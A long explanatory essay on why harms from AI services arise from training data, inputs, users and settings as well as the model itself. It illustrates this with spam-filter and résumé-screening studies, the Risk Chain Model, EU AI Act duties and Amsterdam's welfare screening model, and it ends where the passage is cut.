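# Why the risks of AI services come from data, inputs, outputs, users and surroundings as well as the model

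## The claim, its terms and how to test it

An AI service is something a person or organisation offers to others that relies on an AI model's output. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The service also includes the data the model learned from, the software around the model, the organisation that runs the service, the people who use it and the setting in which they use it. People who study accidents, and people who study bias in computer systems, have long looked for causes of harm beyond the obvious one, which for an AI service would be the model.

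An email spam filter shows the difference between a model and the service built around it. The model only estimates how likely a message is to be junk. The service includes the cut-off above which a message leaves the inbox, the folder it goes to, when that folder is emptied, and the button for restoring a message. Suppose the filter misfiles an email from a hospital. The same model output does no harm to someone who checks the spam folder every evening, but someone who has never heard of the folder may miss an operation.

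AI services often involve three roles. The service provider runs the service and is responsible for it, whether or not it built the model. The user operates the service or acts on its output. The affected person is the person the output concerns. With a spam filter, the user is the mailbox owner and the affected person is the sender, who may never learn that the filter blocked their message.

Researchers and lawmakers have not quite settled where the model ends. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of models. For neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.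 Similarly, under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, models are "essential components of AI systems" but do not become systems until someone adds, for example, a user interface. The European Commission likewise holds that an AI agent will typically count as a system, because it usually has an interface. "Service" is a broader term than "system" because it also includes the users and their surroundings.

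The distinction between model and service matters in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were found guilty of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components around the model had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT, a service, over the personal data used to train the model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, but these could not remove anything the model had already learned from that data.

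### The claim of 2020

Matsumoto and Ema (2020), in *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services*, wrote that a risk can be actualised by the AI model and also by learning data, the input and output of data, users, and usage environments. To actualise a risk is to turn a possible harm into one that happens. They added that the risks are related and that there is sometimes a trade-off between them. In Japan, they observed, one company often supplies the data, another the model and a third the service, so nobody is placed to look at all the factors together. The risk chain is a diagram meant to help those companies do so.

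The factors need definitions before anyone can test the claim. The table keeps to the spam filter and the lost letter.

| Factor | What it covers | How it could lose someone a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples and labels from which the model learned | The examples held almost no hospital letters |
| Model | The trained program, including the design choices behind it | The program confuses real and fake appointment notices although it learned from plenty of both |
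| Inputs and outputs | What reaches the model in use, and the form in which its output reaches people | The letter arrives as a scanned image that the filter cannot read |
| Users | What people understand about the service and what they do with it | The owner never opens the spam folder |
| Usage environment | The physical, organisational and social conditions of use | The owner's employer deletes junk after seven days, and the owner is away for ten |

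Matsumoto and Ema count a user's skill and awareness of the AI as part of the environment. Listing these under the user is simpler.

They used fairness as their example of a risk with several sources and named three biases. Data bias is a systematic slant in the examples or labels. For example, a firm's old records show few women among its successful hires, so a model trained on them gives women low scores. Algorithmic bias is a slant that design choices add beyond what the data contain. A designer might have the model predict length of service, which counts against people who are more likely to take a career break, even if the records are accurate. User bias is a slant in how people choose a system's inputs or interpret, accept or override its outputs, as when a recruiter gives a second look only to rejected applicants from familiar universities. It differs from automation bias, the tendency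 to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can do harm even when it affects everyone equally.

Taken literally, the claim is only that risks can come from outside the model as well as from it, so a single example proves it. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021), from the same University of Tokyo group, gives fuller reasoning that is also hard to dispute. A model that predicted well during development may stop doing so when its surroundings change, and misuse can degrade it too. The open questions are how much each factor contributes to actual harms, whether the contributions simply add up, and how often a fix in one place causes problems in another.

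### Where the idea comes from

The idea that bias in computer systems has several sources did not begin with machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided such bias into preexisting bias, which has roots in social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. The three biases of 2020 correspond only loosely to these. For instance, emergent bias can arise without a prejudiced user, when a program built for one population ends up serving another.

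The idea that harm needs several things to go wrong together comes from the study of accidents. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining a medical mishap. The person approach attributes it to a nurse's or surgeon's forgetfulness or carelessness. The system approach assumes that people err and examines why the defences failed. Reason compared those defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Active failures and latent conditions create the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and may lie dormant for years. In an AI service, a recruiter's hasty click would be an active failure, and a skewed set of training examples would be a latent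 condition.

The Swiss cheese picture can mislead if one imagines that the holes move independently. Two checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they were independent, but might miss one in ten if the same cause defeats both. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of a hurried technologist who mislabels an X-ray and a hurried surgeon who fails to notice. According to the entry, holes in health care line up distressingly often, and more often than independence would predict. A human reviewer placed behind an AI model is a second check of this kind, and is much less useful if the reviewer's lapses fall on the same cases as the model's errors.

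Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, extended the argument to accidents in which no individual part fails. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, discusses the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. Such signals were normal and expected, but the software treated them as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how they would interact. Leveson concluded that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She also gives the example of a gun, which may be safe to fire in an empty desert and is certainly not safe to fire in a crowded mall, though it is equally reliable in both places. The report *Science of Safe AI (2025)* records that participants at a US National Science Foundation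 workshop agreed on much the same point for AI: a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Reason and Leveson are often cited together, but they pull apart on a matter that bears on AI services. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups the Swiss cheese model with models that treat an accident as a chain of events. On that picture an extra slice looks like an improvement. Leveson warns that improving one part may worsen the performance of the whole, because the parts interact. One of her examples is an automated train whose doors must stay shut unless the train is at a platform and must also open anywhere in an emergency. Here, already, is the trade-off of the 2020 claim. (Whether safety can also belong to an AI model by itself remains in dispute.)

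### Changing one factor and holding the rest fixed

A factor contributed to a harm if changing it, and nothing else, would have made the harm less likely or less severe. In the gun example, the place contributed because the same shot from the same gun could have been less harmful elsewhere. In the lander example, the legs and the software both contributed, because quieter legs would have saved the lander, and so would software that ignored signals from high above the ground.

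Both changes would have worked, which is typical. One contribution doesn't exclude another, so finding one on the user's side doesn't show that the model made none. The test also doesn't assign blame, since it would count oxygen as a contributor to every house fire.

Some factors are hard to test separately. Training data shape the model, so nobody can change the data and hold the model itself fixed. A tester can instead retrain the same design on different data to test the data, or train a different design on the same data to test the design. Two factors may also each be enough to produce the same result. If the employer's filter and the owner's own filter would each have blocked the hospital's letter, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a person who tests only one at a time will conclude that neither mattered, so the test also has to remove both together.

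The hardest question is usually what to change the factor *to*, as an experiment on spam filters shows. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during the 2020 US election, subscribed them to the campaigns of 236 candidates and collected some 318,000 emails. In accounts left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates as spam and 8.2% of those from left-wing candidates. In another set of accounts, the researchers moved every message from the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, the figures were 5.34% and 0%. The user's behaviour had nearly closed the gap, with the same candidates and the same service.

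Whether the users contributed to the gap depends on whether the standard for comparison is an idle user or a diligent one, and a claim about "the user's part" in a harm is incomplete without that standard. A user who does nothing has a far more lopsided inbox than one who corrects the filter. But the untouched accounts had no history, so their owners' behaviour cannot have produced the initial slant. Other Gmail users' reports may have, but the provider does not disclose how the filter works.

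The experiment also showed that factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of another. The same corrections that reduced bias in Gmail did little in Outlook and Yahoo, where the filters were biased against left-wing candidates. In those two services, the share of emails marked as spam fell slightly more for the right than for the left, so the gap grew.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement. When Iqbal and colleagues did the opposite in Gmail and moved every inbox message to spam, the gap also narrowed, to 83.9% against 54.2%, because the filter now hid most of both sides' mail.

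The researchers could not isolate the effect of a sender's politics as cleanly, because that would have required candidates of both parties to send identical emails. Instead, they compared emails that were similar in length, links, topic and other attributes, and in Gmail the difference stayed above 40 percentage points. This is good evidence that those attributes do not explain the gap, but weaker evidence about anything the researchers could not match, such as a sender's reputation. Most evidence about real AI harms has the same limitation.

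### An invented case with two biases

Interaction makes it harder to tell how much of a harm was the model's fault. In a hypothetical hiring service, a model screens applications and a human reviewer can overturn its rejections. The model wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants in group B and 4% of those in group A. A fair reviewer overturns half of these wrong rejections in each group, while a biased reviewer overturns 20% of them in group B and 70% in group A.

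If the model wrongly rejects a share *m* of qualified applicants and the reviewer overturns a share *r* of those rejections, then *m* × (1 − *r*) of the qualified applicants stay rejected. The unbiased model used for comparison wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants in both groups. The four combinations give the following results.

| | Fair reviewer | Biased reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | B 2.0%, A 2.0%; gap 0 | B 3.2%, A 1.2%; gap 2.0 points |
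| Biased model | B 5.0%, A 2.0%; gap 3.0 points | B 8.0%, A 1.2%; gap 6.8 points |

The model's bias alone produces a gap of 3.0 points and the reviewer's bias alone a gap of 2.0. Together they produce a gap of 6.8, which is 1.8 more than the sum. The biased model sends six additional qualified people from every hundred in group B to the reviewer. The biased reviewer leaves 80% of them rejected, while a fair one would leave 50%, and that 30-point difference applied to six people accounts for the extra 1.8.

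If the firm repairs the model first, the gap drops from 6.8 to 2.0, a reduction of 4.8 points. If it deals with the reviewer first, the gap drops to 3.0, and the same model repair then removes only those 3.0 points. The model's share of the gap could therefore be either 4.8 or 3.0 points, and nothing in the facts favours either figure, even though every number in the case is known exactly. The 1.8-point difference comes from the two biases acting together.

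One possible convention is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings among its members. It averages a factor's effect over every order in which the repairs could happen. This gives the model (4.8 + 3.0) / 2 = 3.9 points and the reviewer (3.8 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.9, which add up to 6.8 as they should. The convention is often reasonable, but the even split of the joint part comes from the convention itself.

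Whether the two biases together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects depends on how the gap between the groups is measured. Suppose it is measured as the ratio of their rejection rates instead of the difference. The model's bias alone makes a qualified B applicant 2.5 times as likely as an A applicant to stay rejected, the reviewer's bias alone makes it 2.67 times, and both together make it 6.67 times, which is the product of the first two. On this scale, combining the biases adds no extra effect, and the order in which they are fixed doesn't change how much fixing each one helps. The reviewer's bias is now slightly the larger of the two, whereas the model's bias was larger when measured by the difference. Someone who reports that the model's bias was the main cause has therefore chosen a scale, and may not have noticed doing so.

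Dismissing the biased reviewer involves a trade-off. If the firm does so and lets the model's rejections stand, the gap between the groups narrows from 6.8 points to 6.0, but wrong rejections rise from 8% to 10% in group B and from 1.2% to 4% in group A. The reviewer, though biased, was correcting some wrong rejections in both groups. Whether dismissal is an improvement depends on whether the inequality or the wrong rejections matter more, which further measurement cannot settle.

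A narrower question does have a definite answer: how much would this particular change remove if everything else stayed as it is now? A firm that can afford only one repair needs to know that fixing the model would take off 4.8 points and replacing the biased reviewer with a fair one would take off 3.8, but it doesn't need a theory of shares. These numbers are hard to get. Two factors with two states each give four combinations, and the five factors in the 2020 claim give thirty-two. In a real case, usually only one combination has occurred, the one in which somebody was harmed, and everything about the others has to come from experiments, comparisons with similar services, or inference.

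## A service that screens job applicants

Matsumoto and Ema applied their risk chain to a hiring service. They invented a global firm, Company A, whose recruiters decide from written applications whom to interview. The personnel department supplies old applications, each labelled with a recruiter's pass or fail, and the AI development department trains a model to predict that label. When a new application arrives, a recruiter opens it in a browser and sees the model's pass or fail, with the most influential keywords highlighted. The recruiter makes the decision, using the model's output as reference information, then the head of personnel approves it and the applicant hears the result. The decision becomes a new training label. The model retrains every day, and each new version goes live automatically if it gets at least 70% of its answers right in testing.

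Company A also expects a precision of 70%, which means that 70% of the applicants who pass the screen should receive a job offer. The alternative measure is recall, the share of all suitable applicants who pass the screen. Company A cannot calculate it because it never interviews the people it rejects and so cannot tell how many were suitable.

That is a sensible reason, but precision does not count unfair rejections. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each would earn an offer if the firm interviewed them. The model passes 50 men, of whom 35 get offers, and 10 women, of whom 7 get offers. Precision is 70% for men, for women and overall. The service meets its target, but 33 of the 40 suitable women never get an interview, compared with 5 of the 40 suitable men.

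The test before each day's update has a similar gap, because it compares the new version with past decisions and a model that reproduces the recruiters' bias counts as correct. Recruiters also saw the model's output when they made the recent decisions, so bias can reinforce itself, as it can in chatbots that learn from users' reactions.

### Eleven links from the data to the decision

The Risk Chain Model sorts risk factors into three layers. The AI system layer covers the model, the data, the rule-based software around them and the machines they run on. The service provider layer covers the provider's code of conduct, how the provider runs the service and how it communicates with users. The user layer covers what users understand, what they do and the conditions they work in. The user here is the recruiter, and applicants have no layer of their own.

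An analyst first lists risk scenarios and ranks them by impact and likelihood. Company A has seven. The highest-ranked is unfair predictions for a particular country, region, race, gender or age, followed by recruiters relying too heavily on the model. In one lower-ranked scenario, a recruiter runs applications through the service to learn which phrases earn a pass, then sells the phrases to recruitment agents. In another, a stray punctuation mark changes a decision. The analyst then takes one scenario, identifies the relevant factors and connects them in the order they become apparent.

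Suppose a well-qualified woman applies and the service rejects her. The chain begins with the old applications, few of which came from women who passed (data balance). The model has learned from them to mark women down (generalization, Matsumoto and Ema's name for the algorithmic bias link). Nobody can tell from the output that her gender played a part (interpretability), and nobody kept records that would reveal a pattern (traceability). The firm has not written down what a fair judgement requires (fairness), told recruiters that the model tends to reject women (transparency) or agreed with them on who should watch for this (consensus). The recruiter therefore relies on the model (human autonomy), does not know its weakness (expectation), is unsure who may overrule it (controllability) and confirms the rejection (proper use).

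Each link has a control. The controls belong to three stages: preventing the unfair result, detecting it and responding to it.

| Stage | Layer | Link | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | AI system | Data balance | Adjust the ratio of groups, such as men and women, in the training data |
| Prevention | AI system | Generalization | Remove features such as gender and nationality from the model |
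| Detection | AI system | Interpretability | Show which features mattered most |
| Detection | AI system | Traceability | Keep comparisons of results by group, and the grounds for each judgement |
| Detection | Service provider | Fairness | List the points that need care and circulate them |
| Detection | Service provider | Transparency | Tell recruiters about any tendency against a group |
| Detection | Service provider | Consensus | Agree with recruiters on accuracy, precautions and responsibilities |
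| Response | User | Human autonomy | Decide not to rely on the AI excessively |
| Response | User | Expectation | Confirm the model's accuracy and the points that need care |
| Response | User | Controllability | Settle who has authority over the final decision |
| Response | User | Proper use | Check the judgement for discrimination, then decide |

Matsumoto and Ema advise the firm to choose controls that reduce the risk a lot and are easy to manage. They do not expect it to apply all eleven, because some will fail or cost too much and others need data that nobody can get.

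### What the chain leaves open

That advice is hard to follow from the chain alone. Company A is hypothetical, so its case is not evidence that any control works. The scenarios are ranked, but there is no estimate of how often an unfair result gets past a given link.

The missing numbers could greatly change the share of unfair results that get through, but the diagram would look the same. Suppose each of the eleven controls independently stopped 30% of the unfair results that reached it. Then 0.7¹¹, or about 2%, would get through. But only the first two controls change the model's output. The other nine produce records, warnings, agreements and lines of authority, which don't alter an applicant's result until somebody, usually the recruiter, acts on them. If those nine amount in practice to one check by one person, and that check also stops 30%, then 0.7³, or about 34%, would get through.

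Both controls on the model can leave it biased against women. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data doesn't correct biased labels. If past recruiters passed 30% of the men and 15% of equally good women, a model trained on a thousand applications from each group still learns that women pass half as often. Removing gender from the features helps less when other details in an application, such as a career break or a women's sports team, reveal it.

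Removing gender also conflicts with the traceability control, because a firm cannot compare results by gender without knowing anyone's gender. In 2021 Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers measured gender bias on the platform for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they had to infer many people's gender from their first names. A recent amendment to European law has eased the conflict a little by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

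### How far people follow a slanted recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to biased recommendations in an experiment with 528 participants in the United States. The participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, eight of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were matched for quality. Two of these were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

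Everyone did the first round without AI. In three further rounds they saw AI recommendations, which the researchers had simulated to set the bias. A neutral set recommended one White and one non-White candidate. A severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased set matched the behaviour of three real language models, which had favoured White candidates between 61% and 84% of the time on the same kind of task, depending on the job and the comparison. The researchers also reversed the moderate and severe biases to see whether people would follow recommendations that ran against the usual stereotypes.

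Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. For well-paid jobs, they chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 75% under the moderate slant towards White candidates and 90% under the severe one. When the severe slant favoured non-White candidates, 91% of choices had a non-White majority. Under the moderate slants, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Under the severe slants, their choices were 9 to 15 percentage points less slanted than the recommendations.

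Many non-White candidates still got interviews despite the 90% figure, because participants had to fill three places from four qualified people. Even someone who followed every recommendation had to choose one candidate from the group the AI did not favour. Without AI, every qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI was severely biased towards White candidates, a White candidate's chance rose to about 95% and a non-White candidate's fell to about 55%.

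This is automation bias with little sign of user bias. The participants did hold stereotypes, since separate tests showed that, on average, they associated White people with high status more strongly than they did the other groups. But their choices without AI were balanced, and with AI they mostly followed whatever bias the recommendations had. A firm could therefore hire recruiters who choose impartially on their own and still get biased shortlists.

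The design probably exaggerates how much people would defer to recommendations at work. The four contenders were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker, and the experiment cannot show how many would have passed over a clearly better candidate. Each participant also saw the severe slant only once, and two recommended candidates of the same race are weak evidence of bias. A recruiter who saw the same pattern on fifty screens might become suspicious. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias, which gives some support to the transparency control. The participants also came from an online panel, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

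But a low opinion of the AI gave people little protection. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, the severe slant against White candidates for well-paid jobs still lowered the probability of a White majority by about 45 percentage points. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when the severe slant matched the stereotype, and by 49% when it ran the other way. Perhaps they recognised a familiar prejudice and missed an unfamiliar one. Either way, Company A's human autonomy control, under which recruiters decide not to rely on the AI excessively, looks weak, because the AI influenced these participants even though they believed they were not relying on it.

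Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. It measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Participants who took the test before screening chose candidates against the stereotype up to 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. The evidence is thin, though. The order of the tasks had a significant effect in combination with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. If the test helps at all, it may work as a reminder, and its effect could fade within hours.

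Other applicants' pictures can also influence a reviewer. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults judge applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw profiles of real people mixed with profiles that had AI-generated faces, which the researchers had picked for their attractiveness. These participants advanced the real candidates to interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for participants who saw only ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect. No model scored or recommended applicants in this experiment, so a test of a screening model would not have found the problem.

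### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Professional recruiters at Jobindex corrected their model much more than the online participants did. Since 2023, a recruiter who opens a vacancy there has received a list of 100 candidates that a model picked from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can go through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means parity and anything lower means women were under-represented.

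| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone (top of its list) | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiter with the model, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Recruiter with the model, contacts from its list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter with the model, contacts from searches afterwards | 0.88 |

The ratio was also higher for candidates who received more attention. When recruiters worked alone, it was 0.69 both for the CVs that appeared on their screens and for those they opened, and 0.81 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to deliberation. They also suspect that workload explains some of the month-to-month swings, because the company tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, but they did not measure that time. Individual prejudice seems to matter little. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7%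 of the variation, so dismissing the worst few would hardly change the total.

"Fairer" here means closer to equal rates of selection, which is only one measure of fairness and can conflict with others, as in Amsterdam's welfare screening model. The ratio compares all the women in the database with all the men, so a month with many vacancies in male-dominated trades could lower it even if every recruiter were impartial. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because gaps remained within single trades. Women with electricians' CVs, for example, were contacted at 0.59 times the rate of men with such CVs. More balanced lists did not appear to reduce candidates' interest, as the share of positive replies was very slightly higher for them.

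It is less certain that recruiters did better with the model than alone, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.81. Recruiters chose when to look at the model's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. There is stronger evidence that recruiters corrected the model's list, because that comparison uses the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the people the recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79.

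### Why the recruiters corrected more

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not, and found that AI shifted people's choices towards its own slant. Kaya and Bogers compared people's choices with the AI's own results, and found that people brought the results closer to parity. Both effects can occur at once, so it is useful to ask how far people move from the model's slant back towards what they would choose unaided.

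Under the severe slant, the recommendations favoured White candidates 100% of the time and participants followed them 90% of the time. Unaided choices favoured White candidates 49% of the time, so participants corrected about a fifth of the slant. Under the moderate slant, they made no detectable correction. The Danish recruiters corrected about four-fifths, moving from 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.81 in unaided searches. The comparison is rough because the scales differ and the unaided searches were for other vacancies, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

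Time for deliberation is an obvious possible explanation. The online participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé, and the résumés disappeared from the screen after four minutes. Recruiters at Jobindex saw about 106 CVs per vacancy, opened 24 and contacted 23, so they could pass over most candidates quickly and focus on a few. But neither study varied the time alone, so the size of its effect is unknown.

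The recruiters could also leave the model's list and search the whole database, whereas participants in the experiment could only rearrange the same five résumés. The most balanced choices came from those searches. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while the experiment put racial cues on every résumé. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. This is possible, since a CV can hint at gender, but it is hard to balance a list by gender when gender is hidden. A simpler explanation is that recruiters read the CVs and formed their own view.

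Experienced recruiters are a less reliable safeguard than they might seem. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, a pattern he compared to falling asleep at the wheel. If this pattern holds generally, improving the model can weaken human review of its output.

Firms that buy such a tool to save time face a trade-off. Wilson and colleagues mention a company that reported a 90% cut in hiring time after it introduced AI screening. If recruiters need to deliberate to correct a model, some of the time saved is time they would have spent correcting it.

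### Résumés in the model's own style

Company A's chain starts with the training data, but applicants can also introduce bias through their choice of writing tool. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one, without being told which was which, and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same person's career.

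The larger models usually picked their own summaries over human ones. Self-preference is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. In five of the larger models, it ranged from 67% to 82% after statistical controls for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the text. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

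The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with ten applicants competing for four interviews. Applicants whose summary came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. The advantage was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Self-preference may not explain the whole effect. GPT-4o favoured summaries by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, over its own, and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 showed little preference for its own summaries over those of either model. Part of the effect could be a general advantage for machine-polished prose, which would still disadvantage applicants who write without AI. Better writing may also explain some of it, since statistical controls cannot capture everything that makes a summary good. But the three models that the researchers checked against human judges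 chose their own summaries even where the judges preferred the human version, although only three judges rated each pairing. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

Whatever the mechanism, the bias depends on whether the applicant's tool matches the employer's. The same résumé can score higher with one screening model and lower with another, so the bias comes from the input and the model together. An audit that compared results by race or gender could miss it, and none of Company A's eleven controls addresses it.

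Two simple fixes reduced self-preference. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, which lowered self-preference from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in LLaMA 3.3. A majority vote between the screening model and two much smaller models, which had shown little self-preference, lowered it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for LLaMA 3.3. However, the vote may make screening less accurate, because the two small models outvote the large one whenever they agree, and they may be worse at assessing résumés.

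### Who controls which link

Responsibilities are not obvious even at Company A, which collects its own data, builds its own model and employs its own recruiters. The 2021 guide from the Institute for Future Initiatives reworks the case with 16 scenarios and divides the tasks among top management and the AI development, personnel, IT, legal and audit departments. The service provider in the guide is the personnel department, rather than the AI development department as in the 2020 version.

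When the data supplier, developer and employer are separate companies, each controls only some of the ways to reduce risk. The data supplier can balance the old applications but may never see what a model learns from them. The developer can remove features, display the reasons for an output and compare test results by group. The employer decides who has the final say and how long recruiters get for each application. To warn recruiters about a slant, the developer has to find it and the employer has to pass the warning on. Daily retraining makes the division less clear, because the employer's recruiters write the new labels and so change the model after the developer has delivered it.

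The European Union's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers, which Orrick describes as developers and users. "Provider" in the Act therefore means something different from "service provider" in the Risk Chain Model. An employer that runs a screening service on software bought from another company is a deployer under the Act. Company A, which built its system for its own use, would be both provider and deployer.

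The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among high-risk uses. For high-risk systems, Articles 10 to 15 make the provider responsible for the quality of the training data, for logging, for instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits, and for designing the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow the instructions, monitor the system in use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Company A's chain, the provider is responsible for the four links in the AI system layer and must supply the information for the transparency link, while the employer is responsible for most of the rest. The data supplier has no equivalent role, and the provider is responsible for the training data even if another company collected them.

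Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should be able to remain aware of automation bias. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since even people who had a low opinion of the recommendations often followed them. The Act sets no minimum time for a review.

The high-risk duties do not apply to hiring systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other stand-alone high-risk uses, and cites late technical standards as one reason. The postponement covers both providers and deployers, as Data Protection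 Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains, but both must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

Deployers also take on provider-level duties if they put their own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modify it, or repurpose a system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Retraining does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and assessed it in advance, so daily updates like Company A's need not shift these duties. But from December 2027, an employer that pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking may be responsible for training data it has never seen.

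## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Smart Check was a real service that resembled Company A's in that its model learned from past human decisions which applications deserved a closer look. The city of Amsterdam began designing it in 2019 to screen applications for welfare benefits, tried it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Most of the public evidence about its errors comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the numbers, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the officials and their critics. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), itself an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the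 systems that public bodies use.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

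Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a higher share of them, and reduce the bias its caseworkers showed. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

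The model used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show how each feature affects the score. An application with a risk score above 0.56 went for further investigation.

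After the model flagged an application, people decided the outcome. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, describes three human steps. One investigator checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee from a different department made the decision. These steps could prevent a wrongful rejection, but only the first could prevent a needless investigation.

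### What the model learned from past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and such records can be biased even if nobody tampers with them. Their labels may reflect the investigators' own biases, as Company A's could reflect its recruiters', and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. (What a model is asked to predict can also cause bias, as in a health programme that ranked patients by cost.)

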